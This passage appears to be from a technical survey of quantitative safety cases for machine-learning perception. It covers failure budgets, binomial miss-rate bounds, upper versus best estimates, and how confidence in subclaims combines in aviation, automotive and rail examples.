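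An earlier safety assessment had allocated the sign detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight, a tenth of what the limit for minor failures allows over an average flight of four hours. An aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, so the allocation becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Pai states it per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft encounters one sign while taxiing out and one while taxiing in.

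The detector has 12 images in which to find each sign. It has to detect signs from 85 meters away, and at the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the pilot's three-second reaction and the braking take up about 66 of those meters. The aircraft covers the remaining 19 meters in 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images at ten per second. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images. If the network misses the sign in seven or more, the crew gets no warning.

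Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of seven or more:

$$P(\text{no warning}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i} \le 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which i of the 12 images the network misses. Here is the sum for two values of p:

| Images missed | Ways to choose them | Probability if p = 0.1 | Probability if p = 0.124 |
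|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.842 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 | 495 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.63 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 9 | 220 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 to 12 | 79 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **Total** | | **5.0 × 10⁻⁵** | **2.015 × 10⁻⁴** |

Pai solves the inequality with a graph and finds that the highest tolerable miss rate is about 0.124. The exact answer is closer to 0.1239, so the total in the last column is slightly over the limit. The excess is trivial here, but rounding an upper limit down is safer.

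Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, so the calculated probability of no warning is a quarter of the limit. Some of this margin covers sampling error. Pai allows the error rate in testing to differ from the true rate by 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true value, requires at least 26,393 test images to keep the chance of a larger difference to one in 1,000.

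The confirmation rule strongly affects the requirement. By the same formula, the network could miss about 17 percent of images if five detections were enough, but only 8 percent if the software needed seven. The earlier assessment used five detections and a miss rate of up to 19 percent, calculated from a Poisson distribution. Pai criticizes this choice as weakly justified, and the binomial formula supports the criticism, because at a miss rate of 19 percent the probability of no warning is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

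Requiring fewer detections also makes false alarms more likely. In Pai's fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, the detector can malfunction by missing a sign or by reporting one that isn't there. These failures are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up, but the calculation allocates the full 2 × 10⁻⁴ to missed signs and leaves nothing for false alarms. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until they cover false alarms. Pai also acknowledges that successive images are not independent, so a network that meets the requirement may still fail to meet the target.

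### Working to a budget

A derivation like Pai's gives the people training the network a clear requirement before they start. It can also let teams work separately. Krook and colleagues take a limit of 0.01 on the probability that an encounter with a pedestrian ends in a slow impact, and divide it among the parts of the car that sense, plan and act. Each part has a precise specification, such as a maximum error in the pedestrian's estimated position. A computer-checked proof would show that the car never hits a pedestrian if all the parts meet their specifications and pedestrians behave within assumed limits. An impact can then happen only if at least one part violates its specification, so the car meets the limit if the three probabilities of violation add up to no more than 0.01.

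The sensing team can check its share largely on recorded driving data, before the other parts are finished, and can reuse the recordings after the software changes. This would be much harder with a requirement on the whole car, because each change could alter how the car drives and what it encounters.

Krook and colleagues assign the three shares arbitrarily, however, making sure only that the total is small enough. They acknowledge that a specification may prove very hard to verify, which could force a costly redesign. The total may also be too high. The limit of 0.01 comes from the norm for impacts below 10 km/h, on roads where the car meets a pedestrian every 1,000 hours. For impacts above 40 km/h, the same calculation gives a limit of one in a million. The proof covers impacts at any speed, so a violated specification could lead to one above 40 km/h. The three parts would have to share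 the smaller limit unless the developers could show that violations rarely cause such fast impacts.

A team that can't meet its budget may be able to use part of another component's share, if that component doesn't need all of it. But raising the total budget to fit the results would repeat NASA's mistake with the cracked turbine blades.

### A risk budget from the regulator

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that public authorities set targets for AI systems. They point out that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require high-risk systems to be safe but don't give a number for acceptable risk. An authority would publish a maximum failure probability δ and the range of conditions to which it applies. The developer would have to show by statistical testing that the system's failure probability is at most δ. They compare δ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing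 that some accidents will still happen.

Their example is the camera of an emergency braking system, with three failure modes: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an aging sensor. Each mode i receives a limit δ_i, weighted by how often the car meets that condition, ω_i:

$$\sum_i \omega_i\, \delta_i \le \delta$$

The noise is always present, so its weight is 1. If glare occurs in 5 percent of driving time and receives a fifth of the budget, the failure rate during glare can be up to four times δ. Rare conditions can therefore have more lenient limits. This is reasonable when the target is a total, but the system may still be dangerous in low sun.

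The proposal usefully makes a public body decide how much risk is acceptable, and records that decision where people can challenge it. But its division of the risk budget is incomplete. It has no residual term, and the tests measure only how often a disturbance makes the network fail on images it already classifies correctly, so a pedestrian it misses in perfect conditions doesn't count against the budget.

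Levy and Perl set δ at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, the limit that aviation reserves for catastrophic failures. Pai's warning system, which backs up a human as emergency braking does, has a limit a million times higher. Failures of emergency braking may well deserve a strict limit, but justifying one requires an analysis of their consequences, which Levy and Perl do not provide. Their tests also measure the probability that a disturbance to an image causes an error, while the target is per hour, and they give no conversion.

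Their method also offers little prospect of demonstrating the figure. They present no measured results for the braking system. They say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary number of samples in advance, but they don't do the calculation. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take more than 70,000 years to test at a million images per second.

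### Integrity levels in place of numbers

Levy and Perl take the aviation limit as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical thresholds for very complex systems, but aviation does not verify the number for software. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) explain in *Software safety* that hardware wears out at rates engineers can measure, while software fails from mistakes in its specification or design. Testing before release can generally demonstrate a software failure rate of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. They cite an estimate that demonstrating 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 114,155 years.

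Standards deal with this by converting the target into an integrity level. IEC 61508 has four levels. For functions that run continuously, level 1 corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each level above it is ten times stricter. The level determines how rigorously developers have to specify, review and test the software. Aviation's DO-178B standard also assigns levels to software, based on the consequences of failure, but it states that these levels do not imply failure rates.

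A safety case can therefore start with a numerical target and end with evidence that a team followed a process. Habli and colleagues argue that this leaves a large gap, because good methods do not guarantee good software. They cite the safety engineer John McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not consider this conclusive. They recommend adding an argument about the software itself that shows how the test results and analyses support each safety function.

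Levels also cannot be added up as numerical budgets can. Under ISO 26262, thousands of software elements can inherit the level of a single safety goal, as Warg and colleagues point out, and the developers can still claim that level for the whole. If a thousand elements each caused one dangerous failure per million hours, together they would cause one per thousand hours. An implicit assumption in the standard is that designs are simple enough for this accumulation not to matter, which is doubtful for an automated car.

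Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a level and a numerical target for machine-learning components. A number is more practical for a sign detector than for ordinary flight software, because developers can measure the detector's miss rate on thousands of images. By the binomial formula, a detector could meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per sign with a miss rate of about 2 percent per image, which is easy to test. But the formula assumes that the misses are independent, and measuring the miss rate provides no evidence for that assumption.

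## Building an upper estimate from evidence about components

To build an upper estimate, developers list the ways the component can cause harm and split the probability of each into factors. They then bound every factor with data or analysis and combine the bounds using the linking function.

The template by Salay and colleagues applies this procedure to perception components. It works down from crashes to errors on single frames. A frame is one sensor reading, such as a camera image or a laser scan, together with the component's output.

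### From crashes to single frames

Developers begin by listing what Salay and colleagues call hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with the sequences of misperceptions that could cause a crash in it. For example, a car waiting to turn left at an intersection might pull out in front of an oncoming car because its object detector misses that car for several frames or places it too far away. Developers take the situations from the hazard analysis for the whole car, keeping those in which a misperception could cause the hazard.

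The patterns must not overlap, so that adding their bounds doesn't count anything twice. If two patterns can occur together, the developers define a third for the overlap and remove it from the other two. Missing an overlap only makes the sum more conservative.

The bound for each pattern is the product of exposure, misperception rate and crash rate, and the evidence for each factor comes from a different place:

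- The safety case for the whole car should already contain a bound on the *exposure*, the frequency of the driving situation, because the same hazard can have other causes, such as failed brakes.
- Developers bound the *misperception rate*, the frequency of the listed sequences in that situation, by testing the component.
- For the *crash rate*, developers can simulate the situation many times, insert the misperceptions at random and count the crashes.

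A list of sequences that is too broad includes some harmless misperceptions, which makes the estimate looser but still conservative. To check that the list isn't too narrow, developers can simulate random examples of the situation and look for crashes that happen without any listed sequence.

The misperception rate is hard to measure directly, because a good detector rarely produces a hazardous sequence. Salay and colleagues therefore divide each situation according to conditions that make perception harder without changing how the car drives, such as rain, poor light or unusual vehicle colors. Let γ_share,j be an upper bound on the share of cases with condition j, and γ_error,j an upper bound on the misperception rate in those cases. Then

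$$\gamma_{\text{error}} \ge \sum_j \gamma_{\text{share},j}\;\gamma_{\text{error},j}$$

The shares can come from sources unrelated to the car, such as weather records or vehicle sales figures, but they have to fit the situation. Rain is more common when the road is slippery, so the share of rain in all driving would be too low for a situation with slippery roads.

The misperception rate concerns sequences of frames, but a test usually scores frames one at a time. A formula has to link the two, and the right formula can depend on the condition that causes the errors. If rain disturbs the sensor, errors in successive frames may be nearly independent. If an oncoming car's reflective surface causes an error, the error will probably recur in every frame.

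At the lowest level, developers measure how often the component makes the relevant error on N test frames, each consisting of a sensor input x and the correct output y:

$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \mathbf{1}\left[\,C(x) \in E(y)\,\right]$$

Here C(x) is the component's output and E(y) is the set of outputs that contain the dangerous error. The bracket equals 1 if the output is in that set and 0 if it isn't. The published definition has ∉ where it should have ∈, so it counts the frames without the error and would turn an error rate of 5 percent into 95 percent. Unlike the usual accuracy scores for object detectors, m ignores harmless errors, such as missing a car that is too far away to matter.

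The component may have done well in the test by luck, so the bound needs a margin for sampling error:

$$\gamma_{\text{frame}} = m + z\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}}$$

For a 99 percent confidence interval, z is 2.58. Testing four times as many frames halves the margin.

### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in full, in which the car's detector misses a stopped car ahead in so many frames that the car doesn't brake in time. The detector is PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in laser scans. They tested it on KITTI, a public dataset of drives around Karlsruhe.

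The car drives at up to 40 km/h, and its sensor produces ten frames a second. A comfortable stop from top speed takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. Once the detector has detected an object, the car's tracking software drops it only after nine consecutive misses, and the car then stops braking. Using physics and simulation, the group found that the shortest interruption in braking that can cause a crash is 0.48 seconds, which takes five frames. A crash therefore requires the detector to miss the stopped car in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames.

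To get the probability of 14 or more misses, the group uses the binomial formula that Pai used for missed signs. If the misses are independent and each has probability p, then

$$P(\text{14 or more misses}) \le \sum_{k=14}^{55} \binom{55}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{55-k}$$

The group calculates this separately for normal and crowded scenes:

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
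| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Margin for sampling error | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate per frame | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Upper bound on the probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. For the exposure, the group assumes that the car meets a stopped car at every intersection and that intersections are 500 meters apart. At top speed the car travels 1.11 meters per frame, so the exposure is 1.11/500, or about 2.2 × 10⁻³. With a crash rate of 1, the bound for this pattern is

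$$\gamma_{\text{stopped car}} = 1 \times 9.98 \times 10^{-5} \times 2.2 \times 10^{-3} = 2.20 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per frame}$$

The bound in the top-level claim is this figure plus the residual term, which the group leaves unspecified because it analyzed only one pattern.

Crowded scenes contribute 89 percent of the bound because of their wide margin for sampling error. A large contribution to an upper estimate can mean that the component is weak in some condition or that developers have hardly tested it there. In this case, they should test more crowded frames before trying to improve the detector.

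### Which choices are conservative

These are the choices in the case study that err towards overstating the risk:

| Quantity | Value used | Why it is conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Misses needed for a crash | 14 | It assumes top speed, the worst distance, and full acceleration while the brakes are off |
| Frames per approach | 55 | Slower approaches last fewer frames, which leaves fewer chances to miss |
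| Crash rate | 1 | Some sequences are harmless, such as two separate runs of nine misses |
| Miss rate per frame | Measured rate plus margin | The detector may have been lucky in the test |
| Shares of normal and crowded scenes | Upper limits for both | They add up to 101.6 percent, so some scenes count twice |
| Exposure | One stopped car every 500 meters | Many intersections have no stopped car |

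The exposure estimate is conservative only in light traffic, because in a traffic jam a car may have to stop behind another several times between two intersections.

The margin for the crowded scenes is also too small, because its formula approximates the binomial distribution by a normal distribution, which works badly with so few misses. The detector missed three of 67 frames, a rate of 0.045. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.14 at 99 percent confidence, instead of 0.110, and would raise the bound for the whole pattern about eightfold. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, use exact one-sided limits in their analysis of automated braking and warn that approximate ones may not be conservative.

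They also avoid the assumption that misses are independent. The probability that a detector misses an object in all of several frames can't exceed its probability of missing the object in the easiest frame. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of frames at long range, 5 percent at medium range and 2 percent at short range. The probability of missing the same pedestrian at all three ranges is at most 2 percent, however the misses are related. If they were independent, it would be 0.01 percent. It is much harder to build a safety case on the 2 percent bound, but the bound holds even if the detector misses some objects in every frame, such as an unusual-looking car it never recognizes.

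The case study also covers only missed detections. Salay and colleagues assume that once the detector finds the stopped car, the system judges its position and speed correctly. Crashes caused by errors in judging position or speed need their own patterns or belong in the residual term.

Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reuse the template and do give the residual term a value. Their perception component has a monitor that learns the conditions in which it is reliable. They multiply a misperception rate of 0.232 by an exposure of 2.2 × 10⁻³ and a crash rate of 1, which gives about 5.1 × 10⁻⁴. They subtract this estimate from the acceptable limit and use the difference as the residual term.

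The difference between the acceptable limit and the estimate for listed crashes is the most that unlisted crashes may contribute. It is a target and provides no evidence that unlisted crashes are that rare. Adding it to the estimate would always produce the acceptable limit, whatever the test results. A residual term in an upper estimate needs its own evidence, such as a record of how many hazards earlier analyses of similar systems missed.

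### Upper bounds and best estimates

A best estimate is the value that fits the evidence best, and the true value may easily be higher. An upper bound includes enough margin that the true value is unlikely to be higher. Analysts using Bayesian methods often report a third number, the posterior mean. They start with a judgment of how plausible each possible value is, update it with the test results, and average the possible values, weighted by their updated plausibility.

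The three can differ a lot in a small test. In this table, the posterior mean assumes that every miss rate was equally plausible before the test, and the upper bound has 95 percent confidence:

| Test result | Best estimate | Posterior mean | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 misses in 100 frames | 0 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 5 misses in 100 frames | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.102 |
| 50 misses in 1,000 frames | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.063 |

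The posterior mean is not a cautious figure, even though it is higher than the best estimate in every row. If a detector's true miss rate were 0.08, a test on 100 frames would produce a posterior mean below 0.08 about 45 percent of the time, but an upper bound below 0.08 only about 4 percent of the time.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) modeled an automatic braking system, using test data to estimate how often its detector fails, and calculated the probability that the car stays safe. The models they built without confidence intervals as a margin never contained the true probability.

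Cleaveland and colleagues had to account for both sampling error and the error from grouping distances into bands. A detector's miss rate changes smoothly with distance, but a model of this kind treats it as constant within each band. A car at the far end of a band is therefore harder to detect than the band's average suggests. To allow for this, they estimated how the miss rate changes within each band and widened their intervals.

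Averages can be even more misleading when a crash requires many misses. Suppose half of all stopped cars are easy to detect, with 2 percent of frames missed, and half are hard, with 10 percent missed. At the average miss rate of 6 percent, the formula from the case study gives a probability of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ for 14 or more misses in 55 frames. But the probability is 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the hard cars, which account for almost all the risk. Since they are half of all cars, the true average probability is 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, more than a hundred times the figure calculated from the average miss rate.

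### Estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep separate estimates for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night. They designed their method for field data, which developers can collect by running a component without letting it control the car and recording its successes and failures. When the system can't identify the conditions with certainty, the method divides each result among the possible conditions according to their probabilities. If the probability of rain is 80 percent, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

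They tried the method on an object detector and a large public set of driving images. Overall, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65 percent. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22. For r people found and s missed, their estimate of the detection rate is

$$\frac{r + 1}{r + s + 2}$$

This gives 0.25 for fog at dawn or dusk. The method also reports an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2), which is 0.083 for this fog and 0.0001 for all the images together. An engineer can see that the detector does badly in this kind of fog and that 22 people are too few to tell how badly.

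When Herd and colleagues combined the results for each situation, weighted by how often it occurs, the overall detection rate stayed at 65 percent, but its uncertainty was 21 times higher than for the pooled data. They consider the pooled figure overconfident because it leaves out the uncertainty about rare situations and about how often each situation occurs.

Their formula gives a posterior mean, however, so an upper bound requires a further calculation. For fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated miss rate is 0.75, but the 95 percent upper bound from the same data and starting assumption is 0.88. The gap is wider in another of their examples, where the images contained a single truck on a foggy night. The detector missed it, and the estimated miss rate was 0.67. If the detector had found the truck, the estimate would have been 0.33, but the upper bound would still have been 0.78.

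The starting assumption also affects the results when data is scarce. Replacing a neutral assumption with an optimistic one raised the estimated detection rate in fog at dawn or dusk from 0.25 to 0.28, but changed the figure for clear days by only 0.0002. Scarce data is hard to avoid because the number of situations grows very quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three possible values each would give 59,049 situations, most with few observations or none.

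These estimates would fit into the lower levels of the template by Salay and colleagues but can't replace the upper ones. Herd and colleagues count every missed person equally, though they acknowledge that missing someone nearby in plain view is more dangerous than missing someone distant and mostly hidden. A detector that misses 35 percent of people in photographs may cause far fewer crashes than one would expect from that rate, since a car gets many chances to see the people in its path. Calculating a crash probability from the miss rate still requires the exposure, the crash rate and a formula that links frames to sequences.

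### How conservatism compounds

Suppose a bound is the product of three factors, each with a best estimate of 0.1 and a 95 percent upper bound of 0.2. The product of the best estimates is 0.001 and the product of the upper bounds is 0.008, so a twofold margin on each factor becomes an eightfold margin on the product.

For the true product to be as high as 0.008, the best estimates would have to be too low by a factor of two on average. This is unlikely if the errors are independent, because an estimate that is too low will often be offset by one that is too high. If each estimate is as likely to be half the true value as double it, and the errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, then the margin needed for k factors grows as 2 to the power √k. Multiplying the upper bounds gives a margin of 2 to the power k:

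| Number of factors | Margin from multiplying upper bounds | Margin needed for 95 percent confidence in the product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 64 | 5.5 |

The larger margin may be useful because the product of the upper bounds is conservative whenever every bound holds, even if the errors are related. The smaller margins in the last column assume that the errors are independent. If developers measured all three factors on the same unrepresentative drives, all three estimates could be too low together.

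Adding estimates doesn't compound the margin in this way. If three hazards each have a best estimate of 0.1 and an upper bound of 0.2, the sums are 0.3 and 0.6, so the upper bound is still twice the best estimate. Developers can therefore list many hazards without widening the margin much further, but each extra factor in a chain can widen it.

In the case study, the margins compound mostly in the binomial formula. A crash takes at least 14 misses, so the result depends on roughly the fourteenth power of the miss rate, and a small margin on that rate becomes a large margin on the result. Replacing every upper limit with the measured rate would lower the bound by a factor of 170, to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per frame.

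Such a large margin can make a good component look unacceptable. The 170-fold margin covers sampling error, but it could still be far too small if the detector tends to miss the same car in frame after frame.

### Driverless freight trains

Multiplication can also make an estimate too low if the factors are best guesses and the events are not independent. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, estimate how often a driverless freight train would fail to detect an obstacle on the track. Their design is for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h on ordinary railway lines, where people, vehicles and fallen trees can get in the way.

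The train has three detection modules. Each has two channels, and each channel is a camera with its own software. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. Apart from faults in other equipment, which contribute very little, the train fails to detect an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

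Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles and that the misses are independent. A module then misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its camera images, twice in 24 hours. The rate of dangerous failures is

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

This is about 300 times lower than the limit they adopt from earlier railway studies, 10⁻⁷ per hour. A single module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, over a thousand times the limit. (The published figure for one module is 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match the inputs.)

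They chose the 4 percent figure, rather than measuring it, after reading published results which suggested that neither kind of channel could yet get below 2 percent. The final figure contains no margin for error in the miss rates, so it is not an upper estimate in the template's sense. That hardly matters in this design, because even if each channel missed 10 percent of obstacles, the same formula would give 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still below the limit.

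The independence assumption matters much more. All six channels might miss the same few obstacles, perhaps because those obstacles are the same color as the track bed. If all six missed just one obstacle in 830,000 for this reason, those misses alone would bring the failure rate up to the limit.

The group proposes a test for independence between the two channels in a module. Engineers would show both channels the same images, use an algorithm to find the pixels that led each channel to its answer, and check statistically whether the two sets of pixels are related. This could reveal that the channels work in similar ways, but channels that rely on different pixels can still miss the same obstacle. The group has no corresponding test between modules and assumes that different software and training will make the modules independent. To show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than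 one obstacle in 830,000 is missed by all six channels, engineers would need to test about 2.5 million representative images of obstacles and find none that all six miss.

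## Carrying doubt about the subclaims up to the top-level claim

If engineers ran this test and none of the 2.5 million obstacles got past all six channels, they could claim with 95 percent confidence that the channels together miss fewer than one obstacle in 830,000. The 95 percent expresses how sure they can be of that limit, so an author who carries only the "one in 830,000" up the argument is treating the claim as certain.

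### The probability in a claim and confidence in the claim

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to explain the difference between confidence in a claim and a probability stated within it. If a forecaster predicts sun tomorrow, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, a listener can be 95 percent confident in the prediction. The 95 percent describes the forecaster's methods and record rather than the weather itself. A forecast can also include a probability, such as "the chance of rain is at most 10 percent", and the listener still has to ask how far to trust that forecast.

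More evidence can raise confidence in a claim without changing the number inside it. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a safety system that survives 4,602 test demands without failing. This supports, with 99 percent confidence, the claim that the system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. A longer test without failures would support the same claim with more confidence.

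Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish internal from external probabilities, and a case can use both. An internal probability, such as the crash bound γ, is part of the top-level claim, and the steps of the argument have to justify it. An external probability is an assessor's degree of belief that a claim is true, such as 90 percent confidence that "the software is correct".

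An author can also write the confidence into the claim, as in "at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 percent confidence". Bloomfield and Rushby think this would make an external assessment redundant. But the 95 percent usually covers only the chance that the test sample had unusually few crashes by luck, so the claim still needs an external assessment of whether the test resembled real driving.

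Confidence has a different role under each reading of γ. If γ is a target, it stays fixed, and confidence that the system meets it rises or falls with the evidence. If γ is an estimate, confidence is assurance that γ is an upper bound. In that case, the author usually picks the confidence level first, and the evidence determines γ.

For example, suppose a system handles 3,000 representative demands without failing. If its target is one failure in 500 demands, the test gives 99.8 percent confidence that the system meets it. If the target is one in 2,000, the same test gives only 78 percent. An author making an estimate could instead report a bound of 0.0010 at 95 percent confidence or 0.0015 at 99 percent. (Strictly, these percentages describe how often the statistical method gives a true bound. Treating them as degrees of belief requires a starting assumption, but a neutral one hardly changes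 the figures here.)

Confidence in a reliability target was central to the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. Bishop and colleagues recount that the software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the revised figure, and extensive testing after licensing supported it with high confidence. But nobody had stated how much confidence the regulators required, or how far the evidence for the original target fell short.

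### The worst-case rule

Part of the reasoning at Sizewell B seems to have been that experts were fairly confident in a figure of one in 10,000, so the weaker claim of one in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid.

Let P be the system's unknown probability of failing on a demand. An assessor is willing to say only that P is at most y, with doubt x, so the confidence is 1 − x. The assessor's chance of a failure on the next demand is the average of the possible values of P, weighted by how strongly the assessor believes in each. This average is highest if P is exactly y whenever the claim is true, and 1 whenever it is false. Therefore

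$$\text{chance of failure} \le (1-x)\,y + x$$

With 99 percent confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁵, the chance of failure can be as high as 0.01001, or about one in 100. Almost all of this comes from the 1 percent doubt, so tightening the bound to 10⁻⁸ at the same confidence would still give about one in 100. To justify one in 1,000 by this rule, an assessor would need 99.91 percent confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues consider the rule too conservative to be useful by itself.

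It is so harsh because it assumes that a system with a false claim fails every time. Often an assessor can rule that out. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, add a ceiling c, a value that the assessor is certain P does not exceed:

$$\text{chance of failure} \le (1-x)\,y + x\,c$$

With a ceiling of 10⁻³, 99 percent confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁵ gives a worst case of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the claimed bound. With the same confidence and ceiling, a claim of 10⁻⁹ gives a worst case of about 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times the claimed bound. Proving an even smaller bound would barely change this worst case. Developers could reduce it by increasing confidence in the claim or by lowering the ceiling, for example with a separate backup.

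The result applies to a single demand, and using it for each demand in a long series can be far too pessimistic. Without a ceiling, 99 percent confidence in 10⁻⁵ gives a worst case of one in 100 for the next demand. Over 1,000 demands, the worst-case chance of any failure is only about 2 percent, because the claim is either true or false for all of them. Treating one in 100 as the system's real failure rate would make a failure almost certain over the same series.

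Multiplying worst-case figures can also make the result too optimistic. Bishop and colleagues suggest that an assessor can put a component's worst-case figure into a larger system's safety case and be sure that the result is conservative. This works if the linking function adds probabilities. But suppose two redundant sensors each have a worst-case failure probability of one in 100, which gives one in 10,000 when multiplied. If both claims rest on the same unrepresentative test data, one mistake could make both false, and both sensors might then fail every time. The chance of a double failure could therefore be as high as one in 100.

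### How failure-free operation changes the result

Even a little successful operation rules out the worst case. A system that always fails would have failed on its first demand. Bishop and colleagues calculated how the bound falls as failure-free demands accumulate, starting from a claim that P is at most 0.0005:

| Failure-free demands | Worst case, starting at 90 percent confidence | Worst case, starting at 99 percent confidence |
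|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0268 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

A system with failure probability z survives n demands with probability (1 − z)ⁿ, so after n demands without failure its contribution to the risk is proportional to z(1 − z)ⁿ. This is largest when z is 1/(n + 1), which is high enough to matter but low enough for the system to have plausibly survived so far. In this worst case, a small doubt x adds roughly x/(2.7n) to the claimed bound. With 99 percent confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁵, about 370 failure-free demands reduce the worst-case failure probability from one in 100 to 2 × 10⁻⁵, the same result as a ceiling of 10⁻³ on the system's failure probability would give.

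But hundreds of demands can be a lot if each one is a flight and the doubt is about a fatal accident, because the passengers on the first flights bear the extra risk. In their later paper, Bishop and colleagues start from 80 percent confidence in 10⁻⁵ and find that it takes about 1,000 accident-free demands to justify a bound of 10⁻⁴.

The worst case in the table never falls below the 0.0005 in the original claim, however long the system runs without failing, because the method assumes that P is exactly 0.0005 if the claim is true. An assessor can get a lower figure by assigning some probability to the system having no faults. With 99 percent confidence in the claim, including 50 percent that the system is fault-free, 1,000 failure-free demands reduce the worst case to 0.00019. Bishop and colleagues think experts could defend such a belief about a very simple program with a formal proof of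 correctness. It would be hard to defend for a neural network that misses 5 percent of stopped cars in single frames.

All these results assume that the demands are representative of real use and that someone notices every failure. If a failure goes unnoticed, the record looks failure-free when it isn't.

### Sums of doubts and products of confidence

A top-level claim usually depends on many subclaims. In a deductive argument, it can be false only if at least one of them is false. The probability of at least one falsehood is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. If claim i has doubt dᵢ, then

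$$\text{confidence in the top-level claim} \ge 1 - \sum_i d_i$$

This is the sum-of-doubts method. The product method instead multiplies the confidence in each subclaim, which gives a slightly higher figure but requires the doubts to be independent. The sum-of-doubts method gives a valid lower bound on confidence however the doubts are related, although Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume independence.

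They applied both methods to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks that use an AI model. The claim was that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Its three subclaims allowed one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the model. Each subclaim needed evidence and a side claim justifying the use of that evidence. A further side claim covered the division into three subclaims, making seven components in total.

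With illustrative figures, such as 60 percent confidence that monitoring would detect every attack within a day, the product method gave an overall confidence of about 20 percent and the sum of doubts gave zero. Barrett and colleagues then calculated the confidence q that each of the seven components would need, if all were equal, for an overall confidence of 95 percent. Solving 7q − 6 = 0.95 for the sum of doubts and q⁷ = 0.95 for the product gives about 99.3 percent in both cases. They doubt that anyone could reach this level for claims about future attackers and emergency procedures, and the seven components were only a fragment of the full case.

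The two methods agree closely when the total doubt is small, but not in a large case. Here is the overall confidence if every component has 99 percent:

| Components | Sum of doubts | Product | If all the doubts have one shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| 20 | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 99% |

The last column applies if, for example, all the evidence comes from one test track and is sound unless that track is unrepresentative. A developer who doesn't know how the doubts are related can be sure only of the first column.

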